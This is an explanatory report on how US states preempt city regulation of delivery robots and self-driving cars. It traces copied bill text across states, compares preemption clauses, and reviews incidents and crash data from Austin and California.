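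| | Texas SB 969 (enacted 2019) | Arizona SB 1305 (enacted 2020) | Minnesota SF 433 (bill, 2021) | Massachusetts H.3482 (bill) | Wyoming SF 17 (bill, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-word passage on driving technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operation "governed exclusively by" the law and consistent local rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purpose | "cargo" | "cargo and goods" | "cargo and goods" | "cargo and goods" | "cargo and goods" |
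| Speed limit in pedestrian areas | 10 mph | 12 mph | 12 mph | 10 mph | 12 mph |
| Weight limit without cargo | None | None | None | 550 pounds | 550 pounds |

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.3482* combines a definition closer to the older family's with the Texas rules on who counts as a robot's operator. The Wyoming Legislature's *Automated transport of cargo or goods* (2022) uses the Texas definition but leaves out the "governed exclusively by" clause. A search for either passage alone would miss one of the two bills.

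Texas's statute is probably not the direct source of the four later bills. All four have "cargo and goods" where Texas has "cargo". Minnesota's and Wyoming's also bar cities from limiting the hours and places in which robots operate, which the Texas text does not mention. Massachusetts's also bars limits on hours or zones, but lets a city prohibit the robots entirely or on certain sidewalks and roadways. Arizona's bill originally had the same bar as Minnesota's, according to the Arizona Senate's fact sheet of 10 February 2020, but the enacted version lacks it. Drafters in four states are unlikely to have made such similar additions to the Texas law independently. They more likely worked from another draft related to it, or from each other's bills.

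Shared drafting mistakes can also point to copying, because two people rarely make the same odd mistake by chance. Scholars of medieval manuscripts use shared errors to trace copies for the same reason. Texas lets a business entity operate a robot if a human agent of the business can monitor or control the device. Minnesota's bill merges the two conditions, so that the operator must be both a business entity and a human being, which is impossible. The Arizona fact sheet contains much the same confusion a year earlier, although its author may have just compressed the bill's text. Wyoming's drafters avoided the problem by requiring the operator to be a human agent of a business.

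Oklahoma's 2021 robot law combines wording from the two families. The definition in Pocket Law's *Definitions* (2021) begins with the older language about sidewalks and crosswalks, adds a 550-pound limit, and ends with most of the Texas passage. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Personal Delivery Device/PDD/Delivery Robots* (2019), a bill from the 2019–2020 session, also uses the phrase "automated driving technology".

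Amazon and FedEx are the most plausible source of the unseen draft. Both backed the Texas bill, and Wired reported that they had seeded similar bills in more than a dozen states in 2020, the year Arizona acted. But Wyoming's bill came from a legislative committee on transportation, whose staff could have copied Minnesota's or Arizona's text from a public website without talking to any company. States have good reasons to copy, since borrowed text has already been through another legislature's hearings and shared definitions make neighboring states easier to deal with. Political scientists call the wider process policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to others by copying, competition, learning or outside promotion.

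Telling these explanations apart takes evidence from outside the text, such as Starship's lobbying report in Wisconsin or the emails between Uber and a Florida sponsor's staff. A phrase that appears in a company's draft before any state has published it would be nearly as good, but companies rarely publish their drafts.

### Counting copies across the states

The largest count of copied bills comes from "Copy, Paste, Legislate", a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The reporters compared nearly a million state and federal bills with known model bills. They found more than 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, that were almost entirely copied from the models. More than 2,100 of these became law.

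The copies made up about 1% of the bills the reporters examined. This is a minimum, because the method could find only copies of models that the reporters had. It catches bills like Oklahoma's SB 365, but it would miss a robot bill copied word for word from an unpublished company draft. The count includes models from groups on both the left and the right, and a trade association's bill may be sensible policy. The 1% figure measures how often legislators reuse outside text, but not how often outsiders got their way against the public's wishes.

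Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, studied who uses model-bill text in a 2014 article, "Who Passes Business's 'Model Bills'?", and later in a book, *State Capture* (2019). The article uses two datasets of ALEC's model bills and finds that legislators relied on ALEC's text more when they lacked the time and resources to write bills themselves, especially if they already sympathized with business. He describes ALEC as a private source of "policy capacity" for legislators whose states don't provide enough.

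In "Copy and Paste Lawmaking", Jansa, Hansen and Gray compared the texts of state laws on a dozen policies that had spread across the country. They found that legislatures with fewer resources, above all fewer staff, copied more from earlier adopters. This is compatible with Hertel-Fernandez's result, though their study did not focus on ALEC. It is also a reason for caution about his result, since a legislature short of staff will borrow whatever text is available, whether a lobby's model bill or a neighboring state's law. Both studies rest on correlations between states that differ in many other ways. Rosebrook's ride-hailing results also suggest that resources may matter less when an industry lobbies in every state at once.

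In *Text as Policy* (2018), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues tested whether text reuse is a good measure of similarity between policies. They aligned the texts of about 500,000 state bills and compared the alignment scores with three kinds of independent evidence. Bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies, and when the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed them as dealing with the same policy. Pairs of states that shared a lot of text also tended to be ones that earlier research had linked by the order in which they adopted policies.

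These are good checks because none of them depends on reading the bills' wording. They support using shared text to map which states follow which, work that would otherwise take years of hand-coding. They do not test whether shared text reveals a private author, since two Republican sponsors may write alike because they used the same model bill or because they read each other's bills. *Text as Policy* also found that Republican legislators' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled those of other Democrats. ALEC is one possible explanation, but the paper measured similarity between bills and not their source.

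### Language models and reworded bills

Word-by-word alignment fails when a drafter paraphrases a clause or reorders its parts. Newer studies use language models to compare meaning instead. *Learning Bill Similarity* trained models on 4,721 pairs of subsections, labeled by hand according to five kinds of relationship, and on artificially altered text. It compared one model with Smith-Waterman alignment on 1,091 pairs of sections that Wilkerson and colleagues had already coded. But it left out the pairs coded as boilerplate and junk, and a search through real bills would turn up many of both. The comparison therefore shows how well the model sorts genuine matches but gives little indication of how many false ones it would raise.

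*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) applied both approaches to the advice that states give schools about AI. It counted identical phrases of five, eight and ten words. It also used a model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then counted pairs of sentences whose similarity reached 0.80 (a close paraphrase), 0.90 or 0.98 (nearly verbatim). It gives West Virginia's and Utah's guidance as an example of copying from a template by TeachAI, a group that publishes advice on AI for schools. Its charts of shared text don't show who copied whom, so that evidence had to come from the published template, as it came from ALEC's dated act in Oklahoma's case.

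Language models could also do much of the routine work. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes storing bills in a database that a model can search by meaning. The model would find bills that resemble a given text, then call ordinary similarity programs to score them, which is a sensible way to keep the final comparison exact.

Similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than identical words. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used models to compare 91 AI policy documents with descriptions of policy goals. This helps identify the documents' goals, but two legislatures can have the same goal without reading each other's bills. Texas's 2017 self-driving law and ALEC's 2018 act both take power from cities. A model that compares meaning could rate them as similar, although the Texas committee approved its text more than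 a year before ALEC's members introduced theirs.

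## What preemption clauses say and what they leave to cities

Texas's self-driving vehicle law takes more power from cities than ALEC's act does because of a few words. An example helps to compare such clauses. A city council wants to keep delivery robots off a narrow main street at noon, when it is crowded. For clauses that cover cars but not robots, the council wants to keep driverless cars off the same street at that hour.

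| Clause | What it takes from cities | May the council act at noon? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas vehicles, 2017 | Every rule on operation | No |
| North Carolina vehicles, 2017 | Rules aimed at self-driving vehicles | Only by closing the street to all cars |
| Tennessee vehicles, 2015 | The power to prohibit | Not with a ban, perhaps with a safety rule |
| Texas robots, 2019 | Rules inconsistent with state law | Unclear, probably not |
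| Arizona robots | Rules inconsistent with state law, except bans by zone and hour | Yes |
| Pennsylvania robots, 2020 | Every rule except a ban for hazard | Yes, after consulting the company |
| Georgia robots, 2022 | Nearly every daytime rule | No, except beside certain buildings |
| Wisconsin robots, 2017 | Almost nothing | Yes |

### Bans on every local rule

Under the Texas act, only the state statute governs automated vehicles, including their commercial use. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017), the act forbids cities and state agencies to impose a "franchise or other regulation related to the operation" of the vehicle or its driving system. A franchise is an agreement that lets a company use public streets for its business, usually in return for payment and agreeing to conditions. Cities have long used franchises to bargain with taxi companies, and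 the act prevents them from doing the same with companies that operate automated vehicles.

Under this clause the council cannot keep driverless cars off main street while other cars drive down it. It could probably close the street to all traffic at noon. The act requires the car to be capable of obeying traffic law, which suggests the legislature did not mean to exempt driverless cars from street closures and speed limits. But the act does not expressly preserve general city rules, and a company could argue that the phrase "related to the operation" covers them.

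The breadth matters more for business rules. If a Texas city required a license for every taxi, with or without a driver, a driverless taxi company could probably ignore the requirement because the act covers commercial use. The city council could not get help from a state agency either.

### Bans on rules aimed at the technology

North Carolina's 2017 clause is narrower. It bars local laws on self-driving vehicles, except for rules that the state's general statutes on counties and cities authorize and that are "not specifically related to those types of motor vehicles" (FindLaw, *North Carolina General Statutes Chapter 20. Motor Vehicles § 20-401*). The council may therefore close main street at noon to all cars, including driverless ones, if its general powers allow that, but it may not close the street to driverless cars alone. ALEC's act, which Oklahoma copied, leads to much the same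 result.

The case for this kind of clause is that a city should regulate how a car behaves, not what drives it, since a driverless car takes up no more of the street than any other. The case against it is that some problems arise only when nobody is in the car. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a study for the District of Columbia's transportation department, argue that software decisions, remote operation and constant data collection create risks that ordinary traffic enforcement does not address. For example, a city could not write a rule for all cars that requires a company's remote staff to answer a police officer's call within two minutes.

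Tennessee's 2015 clause stops cities from banning self-driving vehicles but leaves their safety rules in place. As reproduced in PocketLaw's *Motor Vehicles Equipped With Autonomous Technology*, it says no city may prohibit the use of such a vehicle if the vehicle "otherwise complies with all safety regulations of the political subdivision". A city that banned only driverless cars at noon would probably lose in court, because even a partial ban is a prohibition. A safety rule for cars using main street at noon might survive.

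In 2017 the legislature closed most of that gap with its Automated Vehicles Act, which forbids cities to "prohibit or regulate" a vehicle that follows the act and "otherwise complies with all laws of the political subdivision", according to Justia's *Prohibited regulation by political subdivision* (2017). The word "otherwise" means that the cars have to follow the city's general rules, but the city cannot write special ones for them. Without that word the clause would be circular, since any new city rule for driverless cars would be one of the laws they had to obey.

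### Clauses that require consistency with state law

Texas left cities more power over delivery robots than over self-driving cars. As filed, its 2019 robot bill, SB 969, made robots in pedestrian areas subject to the act and "any applicable regulations adopted by a local authority". The enacted law adds that those regulations must be "not inconsistent with this subchapter". The two versions make it look as though the legislature took away an open-ended local power at the last moment.

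The new words in the earlier passage repeat a limit that was already in the bill as filed. A separate section let cities regulate robots only "in a manner not inconsistent with this subchapter", and the Texas Legislature passed that section unchanged. According to Public.Law's *Local Authority Regulation*, the section was still in force with the same wording in May 2025.

What a consistency clause takes from cities depends on the rest of the statute, and there the legislature changed a good deal.

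- **Roadsides.** The Texas Legislature's filed version let robots use the edge of a road only where there was no accessible sidewalk. The enacted law lets them use any roadside at up to 20 miles per hour. A city rule keeping robots on the sidewalk would have agreed with the first text and probably conflicts with the second.
- **Speed.** The enacted law lets a city lower the sidewalk limit from 10 miles per hour if it finds 10 unreasonable or unsafe for an area, but not below 7. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center puts pedestrian speeds at about 1 to 3.5 miles per hour, so the slowest limit that a Texas city may set is twice a brisk walk. The filed bill had no such minimum.

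It is unclear whether a Texas city may bar robots from its main street at noon. The city can argue that the act lets it regulate how robots operate in pedestrian areas, and that a rule for one street at one hour is an ordinary way to do so. The act's list of places where robots may operate also begins with "only", which reads more like a limit on robots than a promise of access. The company can argue that the act does not let a city slow a robot to walking pace, so the legislature probably did not mean to let a city ban robots from a street altogether. The company's argument seems stronger, though it is only an inference. Either way, city police can enforce the state's rule that a robot must not unreasonably interfere with or obstruct pedestrians, which helps when a robot is already in the way but doesn't keep robots off the street.

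Arizona's law closely resembles Texas's. The Arizona Legislature's *Local authority regulations; peace officers* forbids inconsistent local rules. It makes an exception that covers the noon case, allowing a city concerned for public health and safety to ban robots from a particular zone, either altogether or at certain hours.

In 2026, Louisiana's HB 606 narrowed what cities can do about delivery robots by replacing "prohibited" with "regulated" in the sentence on local powers. A city council could still set conditions for robots on a main street at noon. But if it kept them off the street for an hour, a company could call that a prohibition and point out that the legislature had deleted the word.

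Tennessee considered the same change that year. According to LegiList's *HB 1684*, an earlier version of its bill would have replaced the power to prohibit with a power to regulate. The version that became law lets local governments both prohibit and regulate if public safety requires it, according to CTAS (2026), the University of Tennessee's advisory service for counties. A Tennessee council could therefore pass the noon rule if it found that public safety required it.

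### Exceptions with conditions attached

Pennsylvania's law on delivery robots generally bars local rules but makes exceptions. In September 2020, the bill would have stopped cities from banning robots but let them regulate in ways "not inconsistent" with the act and the state's own regulations, according to the Pennsylvania Municipal League's *September Link* (2020). The enacted text, in FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8517*, does nearly the reverse, removing cities' general power to regulate robots but giving them a power to prohibit them.

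1. The council consults the "authorized entity", meaning the company that holds the state's permission to operate.
2. It determines that robots on the street in question would be a hazard.
3. It passes an ordinance or resolution.

The council can ban robots from main street as a hazard, because the clause does not define a hazard and requires the company's advice but not its consent. Apart from this hazard ban and a power to open some faster roads to robots, a municipality "may not regulate" their operation. A city that wants slower or fewer robots must therefore either ban them or accept them as they are. It is also unclear whether a one-hour ban counts as a permitted prohibition or a forbidden regulation, so a cautious council might ban robots all day, even though the law was meant to help robots.

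Robert Jefferson, a lawyer who works on municipal law, read the clause the same way. He wrote that cities may do only what the two exceptions allow, and that no court had yet analyzed how far the limit goes (Jefferson (2025), in *New Law Legalizes Robotic Deliveries in Pennsylvania*). His article describes the act as not yet in force, so it is not evidence about later cases. Jefferson also notes that the act protects cities, since they have no duty to make streets safe for robots and the companies cannot sue them for property damage.

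Karina Ricks, then Pittsburgh's mobility director, said the city was working to assert some control despite the act's "general local preemption," according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*. (Ricks later helped write the District of Columbia study.) A company must still notify a city 30 days before starting.

Georgia's 2022 law bars local rules on more subjects. According to the text on FindLaw, local governments may not, with narrow exceptions, regulate the design, licensing, insurance, cargo or operation of the robots, or their access to any sidewalk, crosswalk or public highway.

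- A city may ban robots from sidewalks and paths at certain hours, but not between sunrise and sunset.
- It may ban them at any hour from the grounds of schools and hospitals, and from sidewalks immediately beside stadiums and government buildings, if it owns or maintains the property.
- It may write rules for a limited area of up to seven linear miles, but these may be no stricter than the state's.

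The power to ban robots at night does not help a city protect a street that is crowded during the day. In daylight, the council can ban them from a narrow stretch of main street that runs past the county courthouse, but not from the next block. Trail advocates asked for daytime bans in certain places. Duane Ford, who chaired a local trail group, argued that the people who built the paths should decide who uses them and when (Wickert 2022, *Georgia lawmakers set rules of the road for delivery robots*).

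Under a clause like Georgia's, a change in state law also changes the rules in every city at once. In 2026 both chambers of the Georgia General Assembly passed *House Bill 986* (2026), which raises the speed limit on sidewalks from 4 miles per hour to 7. The bill does not change the section on local powers, so a town that prefers the lower limit cannot keep it.

### Local choice

Wisconsin already let cities ban electric personal assistive mobility devices, such as the Segway, from sidewalks, and the legislature extended that power to delivery robots by adding only the words "or personal delivery devices" to the law. A city may now ban the robots from all or some of the sidewalks under its jurisdiction, or from parts of them. It does not need a hazard, a consultation or a safety finding to do so. The ban does not apply where a sidewalk crosses a driveway.

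The council can keep robots off main street at noon. The sentence doesn't mention hours, but a power to ban them altogether presumably includes a power to ban them for one hour. However, if the state transportation department owns the sidewalk, as it may where main street is also a state highway, the department decides.

Starship backed this act and Virginia's act of the same year. Both let cities prohibit robots on some sidewalks, so a company's involvement in a bill does not by itself predict how much power the bill takes from cities. In 2017, Starship needed legal access to sidewalks more than it needed protection from city councils, few of which had thought about robots yet.

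### Limits outside the main clause

A state can leave a city its power over robots but limit the city's means of paying to use it. Georgia forbids any tax on robots beyond property tax, business license fees and occupation taxes that other laws already authorize. This rules out a charge per robot or per trip, which would be the obvious way to pay an inspector. In June 2026 cities were looking at robots as a way to fund better sidewalks, through revenue and data-sharing schemes, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). Under a clause like Georgia's, a city would mostly have to negotiate for such money with companies that are free to refuse.

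None of the clauses in the table mentions data, but they still affect it, because a rule requiring a company to report its trips, crashes or blocked sidewalks is a regulation. In Texas, the vehicle clause would almost certainly block such a rule, but the robot clause probably would not, because the robot statute has no reporting provisions for a city rule to contradict. Pennsylvania's ban on regulating "the operation" of robots may or may not cover reporting rules. Without company reports, a city has a harder time showing that robots are a hazard, and in Pennsylvania it can act only if it finds that they are.

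Legislators can also limit cities through a definition. Pennsylvania's transportation department explains that the state classes robots as pedestrians with the same rights, subject to exceptions such as a duty to yield to people on foot. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* describes Virginia's rule in similar terms, and New Hampshire gives a robot on the sidewalk "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian" (New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*). An old ordinance against vehicles on sidewalks therefore no longer applies to the robots, so a city needs a new rule that names them. A company could also argue that a machine with a pedestrian's rights may be on main street whenever people may. The argument is weaker in New Hampshire, where the same sentence requires the robot to yield to pedestrians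 and not to interfere with them unreasonably. But it could matter in a state with a consistency clause, where a city would have to show that its ban does not contradict the right.

California displaces city authority over driverless cars without a preemption bill. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers in them. Companies report crashes and test-driver takeovers to the department and file quarterly reports with the commission, according to Buckley and colleagues. Cities issue no such permits, so they cannot withhold them. The arrangement resembles the ride-hailing laws that relied on utility commissions.

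The result in the noon case is close to Texas's. The council can use its general traffic powers on all cars, but a rule for driverless cars alone would probably fail. Unlike a Texas city, a California city can ask either agency to attach conditions to a permit, and it can bring evidence, as San Francisco could with its fire department's reports on incidents involving the cars.

### How many laws preempt cities

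Seventeen states preempted local authority over self-driving vehicles as of about June 2023, according to a table of laws in 35 states and the District of Columbia. Buckley and colleagues reprint the table from the Transportation Research Board's *Multistate Coordination and Harmonization for AV Legislation*. MultiState had counted eight such states in early 2019, so the number roughly doubled in four years, if the two counts used similar definitions.

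Of the 23 states that allowed companies to deploy self-driving vehicles, 16 preempted cities. Of the other 13 jurisdictions, most of which allowed only testing, only Illinois did. This pattern fits the industry's 2017 bills, which combined permission to operate with a ban on city rules. Another possible explanation is that a state with a few test cars, each with a licensed driver, has little reason to worry about city ordinances.

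The table uses the same mark for every degree of preemption, so Texas and Tennessee look alike in it, and the 17 states cannot be divided by type. It also leaves out at least one state where cities have little say, California. The table is three years old and several states have passed vehicle laws since, so 17 is probably a minimum.

A diagram in the same study assigns curb management, infrastructure and "operations permitting" to cities, but cities in the states with the strongest clauses have lost their permitting power.

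Robot laws are harder to count. Planetizen's *Are Robots Coming to a Sidewalk Near You?* (2021) reported 32 bills in 27 states since 2017, and laws in 21 of those states. Smart Cities Dive reported laws in at least 23 states by the end of 2022. The standard record from those years is the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) Legislative Tracker* (Clamann, Podsiad and Cover, 2021). Its description covers size and speed limits, areas of operation, human oversight and right of way, but not local powers. The center's general guide says that states pass the laws and generally leave "regulation and enforcement" to municipalities. This was a fair description of Wisconsin but not of Pennsylvania.

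Seven robot laws show some of the range. On the noon question, Wisconsin, Arizona, Tennessee and Pennsylvania let the council act, though three of them attach conditions. The Texas and Louisiana laws are unclear, and Georgia lets the council act only beside public buildings. These seven are not a representative sample of the 23 or more laws, and the tally can change quickly, since Louisiana was in the first group until May 2026.

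The common claim that these state laws "often preempt" cities is therefore right for self-driving vehicles, especially in states where the vehicles can carry the public. It is right for delivery robots only if partial limits count as preemption. Six of the seven robot laws restrict what a city may do, but five of the seven still clearly let a city keep robots out of some places.

The contrast also appears within single states. Tennessee forbids its cities to regulate self-driving cars as such, but Knoxville has banned delivery robots, according to *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Clemens, 2026). San Francisco cannot license driverless taxis but tightly restricts delivery robots. Florida is one of the 17 states that preempt local rules on self-driving vehicles, yet Miami-Dade County's commissioners were due to vote in November 2026 on speed limits and fines for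 delivery robots (Hits 97.3, *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!*, 2026).

Clemens, who writes for a technology policy institute that favors faster adoption, sees such differences as a reason for Congress to set baseline standards. Robot companies also complain about differing rules, but many of the differences they describe are between states, and a state law that overrides its own cities doesn't remove those. Ritukar Vijay, who runs the robot company Ottonomy, told Smart Cities Dive that getting the states "on the same page" would be a nightmare.

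## What happened on the streets of preempted cities

Texas took away its cities' power over self-driving vehicles in 2017, years before Austin had any self-driving taxis. Tesla opened its service there in June 2025, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. In 2026 the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* web page listed Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as deployed and three more companies as testing or mapping, and none of the six needed the city's permission.

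### What Austin could still do

Austin cannot regulate these companies, but it has kept a public log of incidents since 2023. Transportation department staff collect reports from other city departments and from residents who contact 311, update the log weekly and pass the information to the companies. The city says it does not validate the reports and leaves out incidents that people describe only on social media.

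By early March 2026 the log held 230 entries, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). They include collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that did not follow police officers' directions. The Dallas Observer (2026) counted 31 entries for 2026 by mid-May. That is about seven a month, close to the average since 2023, although more companies were now carrying passengers. The cars may have improved, or residents may have got used to them and stopped calling. The log does not record mileage, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

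Traffic law still applies to the cars, so the city can write tickets. By July 2026 Waymo had received 83 parking tickets in Austin, most of them for stopping in tow-away zones, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, put the fines at $9,325, or about $112 a ticket. Repeated fines of that size would probably lead a taxi driver to park elsewhere, but Waymo could ignore them. It was giving 500,000 rides a week nationally by then, according to the Miami Herald.

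More seriously, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their stop signs out, and the school district's police issued 25 tickets between August 2025 and March 2026. In November the district asked Waymo to pause service during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that the company refused and at first denied that its cars were a threat.

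Waymo updated its software that month. It issued a recall in December, two months after NHTSA opened an investigation. By then its cars had also failed to stop for buses in Atlanta. In January a Waymo passed another stopped bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that a remote worker had wrongly told the car it could go. The cars have not struck a child in Austin. Pickford said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

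A city that issued permits could have made the pause a condition of operating, but Austin and its school district could only ask Waymo for it. But the lasting fix was better software, which Waymo had to write no matter which government demanded it.

Voluntary cooperation worked better on 1 March 2026, when a gunman killed three people and injured 15 on West 6th Street. A Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and the ambulance had to take another route. A police officer drove the car into a garage within two minutes of reaching it. Emergency officials said the delay had no significant effect on patients. The officers had a procedure for moving a driverless car, which Austin had lacked four years earlier, according to a local road safety advocate. In Dallas, where Waymo had arrived the week before, officials were still working out their procedure. Austin has continued training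 with each new vehicle. In September, Leh (2026) reported in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that crews had practiced on Tesla's new model.

### Texas gives the job to a state agency

The 2017 act also bound state agencies, so for years no Texas official could suspend a robotaxi company. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 2807, which put the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles in charge of these companies. Since the end of May 2026, a company has needed the department's authorization for its cars to carry passengers. The company must certify in writing that the cars can obey traffic law and file a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. The department sets safety and insurance standards, investigates companies and can suspend or revoke an authorization.

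The law brought back some of the state oversight that a Senate committee had cut from the 2017 bill, but it still relies heavily on the company's own statement that its cars are fit to drive. It also kept the ban on city rules, so Austin can now complain to a regulator but still can't make its own rules.

### California's cities complain to the state

California's cities cannot refuse robotaxis either, but two state agencies have been licensing the cars there for years. The state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023 despite warnings from San Francisco officials that the cars sometimes stopped abruptly for no clear reason. Fortune (2025) cited those warnings after a substation fire blacked out part of the city in December 2025. During the blackout, Waymo's cars blocked roads, and the company suspended service from Saturday evening until Sunday afternoon.

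On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show. By the end of the night, stalled cars had stopped traffic on key streets and trapped public shuttle buses. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had championed the industry, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He wanted companies to prove that their cars could cope with large crowds before deploying them. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) explained that he could do little more than write a letter. Waymo replied that it had handled other large events, including World Cup games.

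In January 2026, before driverless cars arrived in San Diego, the region's transit board, which also regulates taxis, voted 12 to 1 to oppose driverless services without local oversight, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). Sean Elo-Rivera, a city councilmember who chairs the board's taxi committee, complained that taxi drivers "jump through endless hoops" while Waymo faced a 20-day desk review. The San Diego Seniors Community Foundation called the vote deeply disappointing because many older people need a way to get around as they age at home.

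The board then protested to the state. It argued that stalled cars could block trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout, that the service would hurt taxi drivers, and that cities should have a say. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) reports that staff received 29 letters supporting Waymo, including from the National Federation of the Blind of California and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Staff ruled the protests out of scope because this kind of review considers only whether a company's passenger safety plan meets the commission's existing orders. They referred road safety to the Department of Motor Vehicles and local control to a separate rulemaking.

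Elo-Rivera's "20-day" figure matches the protest period, but the review ran from 28 January to 14 August. In May, staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions. So the blackout affected the review, although the transit board's protest had no formal effect.

Waymo opened to San Diego riders on 1 September (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026). Two weeks later, the city council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution also backed a bill in Congress on how the cars should deal with emergency crews (KOGO News, *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?*, 2026).

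On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company's earlier corrections had not stopped its cars from driving into construction zones. Waymo said the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It had already taken its cars off highways once that year over the same fault, which Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted as its sixth recall.

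San Diego's transportation officials responded with a new call for local control, citing the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026). The trolley incident fits their argument well, since the transit board had raised the trolley system in its protest. The freeway ban fits it less well, because a state agency spotted the problem and acted on roads that cities do not run. The state's order also led Waymo to stop freeway driving in all its markets, including Austin, which no city's rule could have done (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

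That autumn, the legislature gave cities one new power through SB 1246, which allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a company's cars block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). One such penalty could exceed all of Waymo's Austin parking fines combined. From 2028, the law also requires remote drivers and local support staff. The 30-minute threshold, which Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) also reports, is the law's weak point, because the car that blocked Austin's ambulance was gone in a fraction of that time. The penalty seems better suited to a long disruption like the San Francisco blackout than to an ordinary ambulance call, where a three-minute delay can matter.

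### What the crash data show

The best safety evidence covers only Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. It starts from the crash reports that NHTSA requires, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Raw counts make the cars look worse than they are, because companies had to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention, and one crash could generate several reports.

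The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes out of 1,692 records. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. About 22% met that test. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had about 4 per million miles.

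Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024, so the Austin figure rests on few miles and is weak evidence. Judging each report by hand is subjective, but the overall difference is too large for a few doubtful cases to reverse. Waymo itself claims 13 times fewer collisions that cause injury, compared with roughly five times fewer in the IIHS study.

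Waymo did not drive on freeways without a human during those years, so the study's results do not cover the construction zones of 2026. Other companies do not publish their full mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Crash data also leave out most of what San Francisco and San Diego complain about, such as cars blocking ambulances and trolleys, so Waymo can be safer than human drivers and the cities can still be right that its cars obstruct streets.

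Tesla's record in Austin looks worse but is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reviews 17 of the company's reports, which mostly describe curb scrapes, clipped mirrors and other low-speed contact.

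If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to police, as in the IIHS sample, its rate of such crashes would be about one per 260,000 miles, close to the human figure. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in June 2025. Tesla also had human monitors supervising its cars, but Government Technology reported in March 2026 that Tesla was removing them. Fourteen crashes under supervision are weak evidence of how the cars will perform without it.

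### Did preemption bring more cars or more harm?

No controlled comparison exists between preempted cities and cities that can refuse robotaxis. Such a comparison would need similar fleets in both, published mileage and a shared definition of an incident. Austin and San Francisco are the natural pair, but comparing them cannot show the effect of preemption because neither city could keep the cars out. They differed in how strictly their states regulated the cars.

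| City | Who decides whether driverless cars may carry passengers | Driverless Waymo service | What the local government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Nobody until May 2026, then a state agency | Limited from 2024 | Log incidents, write tickets, train responders |
| San Francisco | Two state agencies | From 2022 | Hold hearings, petition the state, penalize long obstruction |
| San Diego | Two state agencies | From September 2026 | The same |
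| Washington, D.C. | The District itself | None | Set permits, caps and taxes |

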